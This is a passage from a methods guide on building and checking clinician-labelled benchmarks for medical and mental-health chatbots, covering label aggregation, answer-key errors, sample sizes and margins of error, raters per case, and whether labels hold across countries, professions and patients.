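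| Tone, length, or how early to offer an exercise | Soft label, or separate scores for each school of therapy |

A majority vote is a poor way to enforce a safety minimum. Suppose each of five clinicians independently notices a dangerous sentence 70% of the time. At least three will notice it 84% of the time, so a majority vote would pass about one dangerous reply in six. At least one will notice it 99.8% of the time, but acting on a single flag also produces more false alarms. If each clinician wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, about 23% of safe replies will have at least one flag, so a flag should lead to a second look and not directly to a label of "unsafe".

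For the sertraline question, the panel could agree that "no need" is unacceptable and always scores zero, then give credit for the other three options according to the clinicians' answers. There is usually no reason to force agreement on style. A cognitive behavioural therapist and a person-centred therapist may prefer different replies, and a developer can learn more from their two scores than from the average.

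A team should keep the individual ratings whichever method it chooses, since it can calculate a majority or a mean from them later but can't recover them from a single label. Lionetti et al. urge dataset makers to publish the individual ratings too, but acknowledge that this can raise privacy and legal problems. With a panel of five, for example, colleagues might recognise a rater from a pattern of answers even without a name.

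### When the label is simply wrong

Some labels are mistakes that almost any clinician would reject. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) cites a speech-pathology test whose answer key listed the ninth cranial nerve, instead of the fifth, as the one for chewing. Some questions cannot be answered. A practising physician who reviewed samples of four benchmarks for *Medmarks* (2026) found one question with a missing electrocardiogram and another whose four options were just the letters A, B, C and D.

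The most thorough re-check of MedQA appears in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google's report on a medical version of its Gemini models. At least three US physicians answered each of the 1,273 test questions, judged the official answer and noted any missing information. Google then repeatedly drew committees of three from these physicians. By unanimous committee vote, 3.8% of questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% probably had a wrong official answer and 0.7% had more than one right answer.

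Removing the questions that the committee unanimously judged faulty raised the model's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8%. Removing those that a majority judged faulty raised it to 92.9%, but eliminated up to 20.9% of the questions. The choice between unanimity and majority therefore affects audits as well as labels. The best MedQA score in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests was 94.7%, and faulty questions could account for much of the remaining 5.3%, which limits what a high score can mean.

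Physicians who check an answer key can also be wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practising clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. When both clinicians disagreed with the key, the researchers could not tell whether the key was wrong, the question was too hard for the clinicians, or their British training conflicted with American practice.

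Agreement among models can help find suspect answer keys. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, all twelve models' answers differed from the key on 107 of the 3,076 questions. The researchers flagged and inspected those on which at least eight models had chosen the same answer. Such agreement may mean that the key is wrong, but the models may also be making the same mistake, so a clinician still has to decide.

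Errors are more common where a language model made the labels. MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate standard medical scores from patients' notes. For its original labels, GPT-4 extracted the facts and ordinary code calculated the scores. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers without seeing the original, and accepted a new label if at least four agreed or nearly agreed. At least 27% of the original labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and in another the code counted part of a coma score twice.

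Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the most disputed answers, one physician per answer, mostly without seeing either label. They agreed with 20% of the original labels and 74% of the new ones. These figures apply only to the disputed cases.

The errors made the models look much less accurate than they were. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. The errors also made the labels less useful for training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on each set of labels, and tested both on the physicians' 50 answers. The copy trained on the corrected labels scored 51.9%, compared with 38.4% for the copy trained on the original labels.

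A team can use the same method to choose cases for its clinicians to re-check, picking those where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the label. But it should also have them re-check a random sample of cases where the models match the label. Otherwise it will find only the label errors that lower the models' scores, not those that inflate them, and every round of corrections will push scores up.

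Corrections also create several versions of a benchmark. MedCalc-Bench's makers have released two revisions, and Ye and colleagues believe that the results Anthropic published in January 2026 used the original labels. A newer model tested on a revised version could appear much better without being more capable, so anyone publishing a score should always state which version of the labels they used.

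## Choosing how many cases and raters to use

A dataset of clinicians' ratings has three sample sizes, though papers often emphasise only the total number of ratings. The number of cases limits how precisely a model's score predicts its performance on other cases of the same kind. The number of raters per case limits how stable each label is. The number of clinicians in the panel limits how well the labels reflect the views of clinicians in general. Three psychiatrists who each rate 800 answers produce as many ratings as twelve who each rate 200, but the twelve give a much better idea of what other psychiatrists would think.

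### Cases and the margin of error

If a model gets a share p of n cases right, the standard error of that share is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. For a model that scores 80% on MENTAT's 183 evaluation questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 183), or 3.0 percentage points, and the margin is about ±6 points. On 28 triage questions, the same score has a margin of about ±15 points, so the model's accuracy on triage questions in general could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

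For rubric scores and five-point ratings, the standard error is instead the standard deviation of the case scores divided by √n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions next to every score.

The standard error formula for a share is not useful when a model makes no mistakes, because it gives zero. A better guide is 3 ÷ n, which is about how high the true rate of dangerous replies could still be after n cases without one. That is 11% after 28 cases and 1.5% after 200. To show that fewer than one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, a team needs about 3,000 cases without a dangerous reply.

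### Comparing two models on the same cases

Suppose model A gets 160 of 200 cases right (80%) and model B gets 148 right (74%). If each model had answered a different set of 200 cases, the margin on the six-point gap would be ±8.2 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. If both answered the same 200, the team can compare them case by case:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 140 | 20 |
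| A wrong | 8 | 32 |

The models had the same result on 172 cases, so only the other 28 help show which is better. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences (+1, 0 or −1) divided by √n. Here it gives a margin of ±5.1 points, so the gap is probably real. Testing each model on a separate set would have required about 2.6 times as many cases to get the same margin. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that pairing has this benefit when the two models tend to get the same questions wrong.

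A team can use the same arithmetic to choose the number of cases in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 80% and 75%, it needs about 1,090 cases per model if each model is tested on a separate set. It needs about 430 if the models are tested on the same cases and have different results on 14% of them, as in the table. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this calculation and can simulate models for which the same items are difficult. It also corrects for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, if the 21 models in MENTAT's main results were all equally good, about ten of the 210 pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold.

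### Ten criteria are not ten cases

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent, so they don't account for the correlation between criteria applied to the same conversation. For example, if a model mistakes the restlessness in the sertraline message for ordinary anxiety, that one error may lead it to promise that the symptoms are harmless, without asking about suicidal thoughts or mentioning the prescriber.

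Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster. If each cluster has m observations with an average correlation of r, the variance of the mean is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 200 conversations, ten criteria each and a correlation of 0.3 between decisions in the same conversation, the variance is 3.7 times what it would be if the decisions were independent. The 2,000 decisions therefore give the same precision as about 540 independent ones, and the margin of error for a result of 80% is ±3.4 points instead of ±1.8. The easiest remedy is to calculate one score per conversation, as HealthBench does, and work out the standard error from those scores.

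Ignoring clusters can make standard errors much too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that clustered standard errors on two popular benchmarks were sometimes more than three times as large as simple ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

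MENTAT's 1,098 prompts with different ethnicities come from the same 183 questions. They are useful for comparing versions of a question, but treating them as 1,098 separate cases would give a margin of ±2.4 points instead of about ±6. Averaging over models can also make the margin look too narrow. Lamparth and colleagues report an average triage accuracy of 51%, plus or minus 3 points, across all their models. Every model answered the same set of at most 28 questions, so an unusually hard set would have lowered all the scores together. The margin for triage questions in general is probably much wider.

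### Raters per case

More raters make the average rating of each answer more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The ICC in the formula is for a single rater. The three psychiatrists discussed in an earlier section had a pooled ICC of 0.269, so the formula gives 0.807 ÷ 1.538 = 0.52 for the average of their ratings. Jafari and colleagues calculated 0.525 directly from the ratings.

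| Raters per answer | Reliability if the ICC is 0.269 | Reliability if the ICC is 0.087 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 42 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

To reach a reliability of 0.80, a common target, the team would need eleven psychiatrists for ratings like the pooled ones and about 42 for the boundaries scale, where the ICC was 0.087. The estimate of 42 is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for that ICC (0.051 to 0.123) corresponds to a range of 29 to 75 psychiatrists. The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries when rating GPT-5's answers, so a pilot that used only another model's answers could have suggested too few raters.

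An average is reliable if another group of similar clinicians would reproduce it, but it can still be wrong. If most psychiatrists read "I can't sit still" as anxiety when the person has akathisia, a group of eleven will consistently agree on the wrong rating. On the boundaries scale, the psychiatrists applied different standards. A second group of 42 would produce about the same average as the first, but a developer still would not know whether a reply needs an explicit reminder that it comes from an AI.

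### Thousands of ratings from three people

Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists gave 8,640 ratings in all, and their individual averages were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. Treating each psychiatrist as one observation gives a mean of 3.86 with a margin of ±0.7, using a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96 because there are only three observations. On the boundaries scale, the same method gives a margin that covers the whole range from 1 to 5. If all 8,640 ratings were independent and had a standard deviation of one point, the margin for their overall mean would be about ±0.02.

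Another thousand answers from the same three psychiatrists would hardly reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from not knowing how strict a fourth psychiatrist would be. Using twelve psychiatrists whose averages varied by the same amount would narrow the overall margin to about ±0.2. That figure assumes they are a random sample of the profession, which panels almost never are.

Differences in how strict psychiatrists are distort comparisons between models less when the same psychiatrists rate every model's answers. But a psychiatrist can still distort the comparison by rating one model more strictly for its style, for example because it rarely gives disclaimers.

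A study can use more raters without collecting more ratings per case. CounselBench had 100 raters but only five per question. This took no more rating time than having the same five people rate everything, although recruiting and training 100 people takes far more work.

### Thirty questions, 13 clinicians and 9,000 replies

The numbers of raters, questions and repeated runs all matter in a 2025 study of suicide-related questions by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, calls the study the most methodologically robust evidence to date on how chatbots' responses compare with clinical benchmarks. Petrova (2025) describes the design in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions from 1 to 5 for the risk that a direct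 answer could help someone harm themselves. The team averaged the ratings to sort the questions into five levels, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. Two researchers coded all 9,000 replies as direct or not.

The panel consisted of three psychiatrists and ten psychologists, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team. The follow-up also shows that each risk level had few questions: six at very high, five at high, ten at medium, five at low and four at very low.

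Thirteen raters per question is generous. Even if they agreed no better than Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, the reliability of their average would be 0.83. But if the ratings of a question had a standard deviation of one point, its average would have a margin of error of ±0.6, enough to move a borderline question to a different level. The clinicians were also a convenience sample, and McBain's team acknowledged that a different group might have rated the questions differently.

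HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) reports that Gemini gave direct answers far less often than ChatGPT (adjusted odds ratio 0.09). This is the study's firmest result, because the gap is large and Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all answered the same questions. The finding that Claude gave direct answers more often than ChatGPT (odds ratio 2.01) is less secure. Claude gave fewer direct answers than ChatGPT to the high-risk questions (69% against 78%), so a different mix of questions could have reversed the order.

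The chatbots never answered a very-high-risk question directly. Their 1,800 refusals leave little doubt about how those versions handled those six questions, but chatbots that would directly answer up to 39% of similar questions might also have answered none of these six. Cantor and colleagues' tests of newer models show how much questions at the same risk level can differ. Three of the six very-high-risk questions drew only 3 direct answers in 3,000 attempts, while rates for the other three ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on whether the team used the public app or the developers' interface.

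The first study used too few questions to support the claim that chatbots failed to distinguish the levels in between. The claim rests on finding no statistically significant difference between very-low-risk questions and those at low, medium or high risk. With only four to ten questions per level, even a large difference could go undetected. In the follow-up, the odds ratio for low against very low risk was 3.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 170, even though there were 9,000 replies to the nine questions involved. The follow-up did find significantly fewer direct answers at medium and high risk. The newer models may be better at telling the levels apart, or the first study may have been too small to show that the older ones could.

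A high rate of direct answers does not necessarily mean poor alignment with clinicians, because the clinicians rated the risk of a direct answer, not whether a chatbot should give one. Two of the ten medium-risk questions ask for advice about suicidal thoughts, and Cantor and colleagues note that a direct answer with crisis resources can be the right response to such requests.

Researchers who later used the 30 questions have also counted repeated runs as independent evidence. Stamatis and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered the six very-high-risk questions directly 13.67% of the time, and reported a significant difference from their own chatbot, Ash (p < 0.001). Almost all of the direct answers came from one question, which GPT-5.1 answered directly in 81% of runs, while the other five together produced about one direct answer in 500 runs. If the unit of analysis is the question rather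 than the run, the margin of error on the 13.67% is roughly ±35 points. The result is good evidence of a fault on one question but poor evidence about very-high-risk questions in general.

McBain's team could have learned more from the same 9,000 replies by asking each model 300 questions ten times instead of 30 questions 100 times. Suppose the rate of direct answers varies between questions at one level with a standard deviation of 40 points. Five questions with 100 runs each give a standard error of about 18 points for that level's average rate, and fifty questions with ten runs each give about 6. But the thirteen clinicians would have had to provide 3,900 ratings instead of 390, or 1,500 if only five of them had rated each question.

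### More cases or more raters?

At five minutes per rating, clinicians can complete 2,400 ratings in 200 hours, or 600 for each of four models. The table shows three ways to allocate them. It assumes a five-point scale on which ratings have a standard deviation of one point and a single-rater ICC of 0.269, and it leaves out uncertainty from the choice of panel.

| Cases | Raters per answer | Margin on a model's mean score | Reliability of each answer's rating |
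|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | ±0.08 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 3 | ±0.10 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 6 | ±0.12 | 0.69 |

For a fixed number of ratings, rating each case once gives the narrowest margin of error on the mean, because each new case reduces the error from both case selection and raters. A second rating of the same answer reduces only the rater error. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) confirmed this with real ratings, where rating a set of documents once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

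*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this. In its simulations, based on seven datasets, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible comparisons than collecting fewer responses on more items. This is probably because some scoring methods compare a model with the whole spread of human responses to an item, which is hard to estimate from a few ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of ratings per item further, from 40 to 100 on one dataset. Such numbers are realistic for crowd workers but not for clinicians, since 2,400 ratings would cover only six cases with 100 clinicians per answer.

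The right balance between more cases and more raters per case depends on what the labels are for. To get average scores or rank models, the team should collect one rating per answer on as many cases as possible, and have a second clinician rate about a tenth of the answers to measure agreement. The same clinician should rate all the models' answers to a case, and the team should divide the cases among as many clinicians as it can train.

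If each label will be used individually, as in an answer key or a safety decision, the team should put the ICC from a pilot into the Spearman-Brown formula and use as many raters as it gives. If that number is more than about five, rewriting the criterion is probably a better use of the raters' time. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77 with a detailed rubric. If that alpha approximates a single-rater ICC, two raters would give a reliability of 0.87. Soft labels need the most raters. An even split has a margin of error of about ±44 percentage points with five clinicians and ±22 with 20.

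This rule assumes that the cases already exist. If the 200 hours must also cover writing them, a second rating becomes more attractive, because it costs less time than a new case. For average scores, the best number of raters per answer is about:

√((time to write a case ÷ time for one clinician to rate it) × ((1 − ICC) ÷ ICC))

Suppose writing and checking a case takes an hour, and rating four models' answers to it takes a rater 20 minutes. With an ICC of 0.269, the formula gives √(3 × 2.72) = 2.9, so the team should use three raters. In the 200 hours, they can cover 100 cases, with a margin of ±0.14 on a model's mean, compared with ±0.16 for 150 cases rated once. If a clearer rubric raised the ICC to 0.7, the formula would give 1.1, and the team could use one rater per answer.

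## Checking whether the labels hold beyond the panel

Margins of error show how much a score might change with other cases or clinicians of the same kind, but they don't account for users who live under different laws or want different things from a chatbot. A team could have twenty careful American psychiatrists label 1,000 cases, report narrow margins and still misjudge how well a chatbot serves people in Japan. The table gives an example of each kind of change that can make a sound label wrong.

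| What changes | A label that may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Country or legal system | Involuntary admission, or an American billing code, as the best answer to a MENTAT question |
| Language or culture | Points for advising a pregnancy test "if sexually active", where users would find the phrase intrusive |
| Profession or school of therapy | Points for suggesting cognitive behavioural therapy, which some of CounselBench's raters flagged as unauthorised advice |
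| Reader | High marks for a long, complete answer that a patient with little schooling can't follow |
| Model | "Advises contacting the prescriber", when a newer model offers to book the appointment itself |
| Length of conversation | "Reassures the person", when they have asked the same thing thirty times and the reassurance now feeds the anxiety |

The easiest problems to foresee are those that arise when the labels are used in another country. MENTAT's billing answers, which Lamparth and colleagues meant only for American care, do not apply to a psychiatrist on a public salary. A decision to admit someone against their will depends on the law, which differs between countries, as well as on clinical judgement. The diagnosis questions probably carry over better, since psychiatrists in many countries know the American manual they are based on.

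Longer conversations need their own labels, because care can be poor overall even when each reply is acceptable. *MindEval* (2025), Sword Health's benchmark, uses a language model to judge whole therapy conversations on five aspects drawn from the American Psychological Association's guidelines for supervising therapists.

### HealthBench in Japan and India

Criteria that look universal often contain national assumptions. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to assess whether HealthBench would suit Japan. The model rated 82.1% of the conversations as usable unchanged, but only 39.1% of the criteria. The 39.1% figure probably overstates the problem. The counts behind it add up to 5,000, the number of conversations, so the model seems to have rated each conversation's criteria together, as one rubric. A single unsuitable criterion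 could then make the whole rubric fail. With about ten criteria per rubric, 61% of rubrics would fail even if only 9% of criteria needed changing.

For *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafted Japanese versions of the criteria for 79 conversations. A specialist physician accepted or changed each criterion, and two other physicians checked the result. The team then compared the revised rubrics with a plain machine translation by having an LLM judge grade answers from 18 models.

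In one conversation about chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, the translated rubric gave 9 points for naming Brazil's emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers earned them. After the physicians replaced those numbers with Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 answers earned the points. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the revised one.

Across the 44 conversations that were identical in both versions, the judge reversed its decision on 17.7% of the reworded criteria and 25.5% of those adapted to Japan. It also reversed its decision on 7.3% of the unchanged criteria, so a reversal rate of that size is noise. The models' average score rose by only 0.027, and about 14 of the 153 possible pairs of models changed places. A developer who only wants a rough ranking could therefore use the translation, but it would not be enough for one who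 wants to know whether a chatbot sends people in Japan to the right emergency service.

Some of the difference comes from faults in the original rubrics rather than from differences between countries. These faults made up more than a third of the problems that the physicians corrected, including one that deducted 8 points for giving desirable first-aid instructions. The physicians also started from a model's draft and kept 80.7% of its proposals, so they may have accepted criteria that they wouldn't have written themselves. A panel that labelled the cases from scratch would give a clearer comparison between countries, but published examples are hard to find.

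Scores for conversations about psychological support hardly changed, but this may not mean that mental-health criteria apply well in other settings. Hisada and colleagues' seven board-certified specialists were in cardiology, gastroenterology, obstetrics and gynaecology, and neurology, and a psychiatrist might have found more to change.

In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues (2025) tested Myna Bolo, a chatbot that gives women in an underserved community in Mumbai information on sexual and reproductive health. It was given 244 single-message HealthBench questions on the subject, and the automated grader scored its answers consistently low. One question was "Can I breastfeed in public what are the laws?" The chatbot replied that India doesn't prohibit it and suggested a shawl for privacy. The rubric required the answer to cover American legal protections and differences between countries.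 That criterion is reasonable for a chatbot with users everywhere, since the question names no country, but it is a poor way to judge one that serves only Mumbai.

Differences in local practice don't explain every low score. In another case, a woman who gave birth two weeks ago is crying every day and asks for medicines or home remedies. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. It lost points for not mentioning drugs such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues object that these drugs need a prescription in India, but they need one in the United States too. The reply, as the paper summarises it, also included no question about thoughts of suicide, so an Indian psychiatrist might have marked it down as well. Two of the paper's own authors reviewed the criteria, one with a background in public health and the other with training in reproductive health.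 They did not count how many criteria were unfair, so the study shows that the mismatch exists but not how common it is.

### Criteria from other specialties

Labels also have to hold across professions. HealthBench's physicians came from 26 specialties, and a psychiatrist or therapist might not accept what a surgeon or paediatrician wrote about depression. *HealthBench-Psych*, published in August 2026, seems at first to test this.

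Its three reviewers were a physician, a clinical social worker and a counsellor. A language model first screened HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The reviewers then chose the 610 about mental health, using the two rounds of blinded review described earlier, and the team scored 20 models on them.

The clinicians recorded whether the user's main need was a mental-health concern and which category it belonged to, but they were not asked about the criteria. *HealthBench-Psych* therefore does not show whether mental-health clinicians accept criteria written by other physicians. The clinicians were also English speakers who had only machine translations of the 123 conversations in other languages, so clinicians who speak those languages might not agree even with the selection of conversations.

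The scores don't settle the question either. With the grader OpenAI uses, GPT-4.1 scored 0.483 on the mental-health conversations and 0.48 on the whole of HealthBench, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.499 and 0.52 respectively. These models may handle mental health about as well as the rest of medicine, or physicians from every specialty may reward the same general qualities, such as thoroughness, and miss what a therapist would look for.

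A small review could help decide between these explanations. A random sample of 60 of the 610 conversations would contain roughly 580 criteria. Three mental-health clinicians could mark each criterion as acceptable, wrong or badly weighted, and add any that were missing. At 20 seconds per criterion, this would take each of them a little over three hours, plus the time to read the conversations. The existing scores would probably stand if the clinicians rejected 3% of the criteria, but developers should stop quoting those scores as evidence about mental health if the clinicians rejected 30% or added the same missing criterion to half of the rubrics.

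### Patients rating the same answers

Clinicians and patients sometimes rank answers alike. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, licensed therapists rated Gemini's answers above those of human therapists on all six scales, which included clarity and professional acceptability. They also preferred Llama's answers to the human therapists' on most scales, but by a smaller margin. General users' ratings showed similar trends.

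*Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports a much wider gap. Physicians' answers received 5.00 from experts on all three measures, but between 2.1 and 2.5 from patients. The experts' scores had no spread, which is rare when people actually rate answers, so the researchers may have set the physicians' answers to 5 as the reference. If so, the gap would show that patients gave the reference answers low ratings, not that experts and patients disagreed.

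Dey and colleagues give one possible reason. Their earlier work with communities found that users, especially those with limited literacy, want brief next steps and warning signs, but HealthBench's model answers often run to several hundred words in the style of a guideline.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people assessed three models' answers to 30 posts from a medical forum on Reddit. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while the lay participants rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the answer. Because the two groups used different scales, their agreement can't be measured directly, but their ratings can be used to find answers that lay people trust and physicians think harmful, which is more useful. A team that borrows this design should add one question for both groups, such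 as "Would this reply help the person who wrote the message?" It should also recruit people who have had the problem, since a lay person who has never taken an antidepressant has to guess whether a reply about one would help, almost as much as a clinician does.

Patients can also help to write the rubric. People with lived experience of mental-health problems contributed to the one for *K-Bench*. *HealthBench-Psych* also planned for such a reviewer in its first screening rubric, but the three clinicians cast the study's final votes. Patient input on the rubric doesn't replace ratings from patients, because two or three people on a committee may not want what other patients want.

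### Anchoring labels in guidelines

Another response to doubts about a panel is to rely less on its opinion. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench risks turning regional biases and individual clinicians' habits into the standard, with the worst effects in poorer countries. They propose basing the scoring on clinical practice guidelines, which health authorities or medical societies write after reviewing the evidence.

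The proposal described in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) would link each criterion to a guideline and base its points on the strength of the evidence under GRADE, a widely used rating system. Scorers could override the guideline when the context called for it. The guidelines would be under version control, so that when one changed, a team could find every label that depended on the old edition. The proposal draws on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines, but it includes no evaluation results.

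Others have since built datasets along these lines. *GAPS* (2025) generates rubrics automatically from guidelines, on the grounds that physicians give no transparent reason for weighting one point above another. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of regional differences. The team, mostly at Google, used Gemini to compare the US and International editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. Gemini then wrote 731 patient scenarios on points where the editions differ, each with a US version and an International one.

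On average, seven Gemini models followed the US advice 11.1 percentage points more often than the International advice. Giving them the right edition to read cut the gap to 5.4 points, so about half of the original gap probably arose because the models didn't know or didn't apply the local advice. When the models read the wrong region's edition, their scores fell sharply, so an answer that deserves full marks under one edition can evidently fail under the other.

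Guidelines have the widest gaps where mental-health panels disagree most. A guideline can support a warning that sertraline may increase suicidal thoughts in young people, but it is much less likely to cover whether a chatbot should comfort the person before asking about suicidal thoughts. Even BMJ Best Practice relies on expert opinion where evidence is scarce. Filtering for quality can widen the gaps. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) describes a collection of 6,115 documents that shrank to 4,792 after a language model removed weaker ones, such as consensus statements, which experts often write because there are too few trials.

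Differences between national guidelines also remain. The International edition draws on American, British, European and other guidelines, and for some topics mainly on British and European ones, so it may suit practice in Nairobi little better than the US edition does. Where Kenyan and World Health Organization guidelines conflict, someone still has to choose between them.

A well-documented label can also be outdated if it is tied to an old guideline, since medical societies may take several years to revise one. References that are updated more often require teams to recheck their labels more often. Between December 2025 and September 2026, BMJ's editors revised 283 US topics, and Gemini classified 140 of the revisions as changing the clinical advice. Many of these changes probably affect only one detail of a long article, but a team would have to check which of its labels use that detail.

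Weighting criteria by evidence raises a different problem, because the strength of the evidence for a criterion doesn't measure the danger of failing it. Advice on sleeping better might be backed by excellent trials, while asking a particular person about suicide might rest on weaker studies. Weighting by evidence would then give the sleep advice more points, which few psychiatrists would do.

Scoring for strict adherence to recommendations can also penalise sensible care. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' study, nine primary care physicians followed the recommendations in 50.5% of 200 scenarios, although 2% of their plans contained a major deviation. More than half of the scenarios involved hospital or specialist care outside their usual work. Doctors also write short notes and spread tests over several visits, and both habits can count as omissions on a checklist.

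Guidelines therefore seem most useful for the factual part of a rubric. A team could tag each criterion with either its source guideline and edition or "panel opinion", and report a separate score for each group. If a model did well on the guideline criteria and badly on the panel-opinion criteria, readers would know that the result depended on who was on the panel.

### Agreement does not show that patients benefit

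Clinicians in every country could agree on a label and still be wrong about what helps. Suppose every psychiatrist prefers a reply that tells the person in the sertraline message to ring their prescriber today. People who receive that reply might ring, or they might feel dismissed, close the chat and stop taking the tablets. Asking more psychiatrists would not reveal which happens.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI repeats two mistakes from 1990s medicine. Doctors relied too much on individual opinion, and trials relied too much on surrogate endpoints, such as a blood level used in place of survival. Kaul and Khurshid say developers make both mistakes when they train and test models on human opinions and texts instead of what happened to treated patients. They also criticize guidelines, which can hide uncertainty and differences between patients.

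No published study appears to have tested whether models that score higher on a clinician-labelled benchmark produce better patient outcomes. Kim and Yoon's correlations, described in the first section, compare benchmarks with other tests of models, not with patients' health.

The closest evidence is a randomised trial in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. In 16 clinics, 103 clinical officers saw 9,691 patients, working with or without an AI tool that checked their notes and flagged possible mistakes. According to epocrates, blinded reviewers found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the group with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not significant.

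This pattern should worry anyone who relies on clinicians' ratings, but the trial does not prove that the reviewers were wrong. Failures were rare, and the margin of error on the difference was about ±0.6 points even ignoring the grouping of patients by clinician, so the tool could have prevented a fifth of the failures without the trial detecting it. Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect, which might have caused no obvious trouble for months. The trial tested advice that clinicians could ignore, so it provides little evidence about a chatbot that talks to patients directly.

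A mental-health team could test some of its labels more directly by taking two replies that the panel considers safe but rates very differently, giving each to half of a group of consenting users, and asking a week later whether they had contacted their prescriber and how they felt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in contact from 40% to 45%, the team would need about 1,500 users in each half. Nobody could ethically run such a trial with a reply that the panel considers dangerous. The criteria with the largest penalties must therefore rest on clinical judgement and on evidence from elsewhere, such as reports of harm.

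### Tests to run

Most teams can't afford an outcome trial, but they can check whether a different panel would assign the same labels. The first test is to **hold out a second panel**. Before the project starts, the team recruits a few clinicians from another country or profession and keeps them out of the rubric discussions. These clinicians label a sample of the same cases without seeing the first panel's labels.

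The team should compare agreement between the panels with agreement within each one. If two American psychiatrists agree on 80% of cases, and an American and a Kenyan psychiatrist agree on 78%, the change of country has added little disagreement. If the second figure is 55%, the labels depend on the country. A sample of 40 cases gives a margin of about ±12 points on an agreement of 80%, so it can reveal a large drop in agreement but not a small one. The team should also score its models against each panel's labels, since the models may rank in the same order even if the panels disagree on many cases.

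The second test is to **report scores by rater group**. Suppose a model matches psychiatrists' labels on 75% of cases and counsellors' labels on 60%. The average of 67.5% would hide that counsellors disagree with the model on 40% of cases. Both groups have to label the same cases, or the difference could mean that one group had harder ones. Patients' ratings should appear as a separate score, because averaging them with clinicians' ratings would let a comforting tone offset a dangerous omission.

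The third is to **re-label a sample each year**. Half the sample should be random, and half should be cases whose guideline has changed. Clinicians should not see the old labels, and the team should allow for ordinary inconsistency. If clinicians change 10% of their labels when they repeat cases after a few days, a 12% change after a year is not a sign that practice has changed. The yearly sample should also include replies from current models, and clinicians should note anything important in them that the criteria don't cover. For example, a model might offer to book the appointment with the prescriber. The panel would then have to decide whether the offer earns the 6 points for advising contact, and whether the model should have asked about suicidal thoughts first.

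## Checking a language-model grader against clinicians

In most current benchmarks, clinicians write and weight the criteria, and an LLM judge applies them to every new answer. Applying a criterion mostly requires careful reading, and grading one model on HealthBench would take a clinician about 270 hours.

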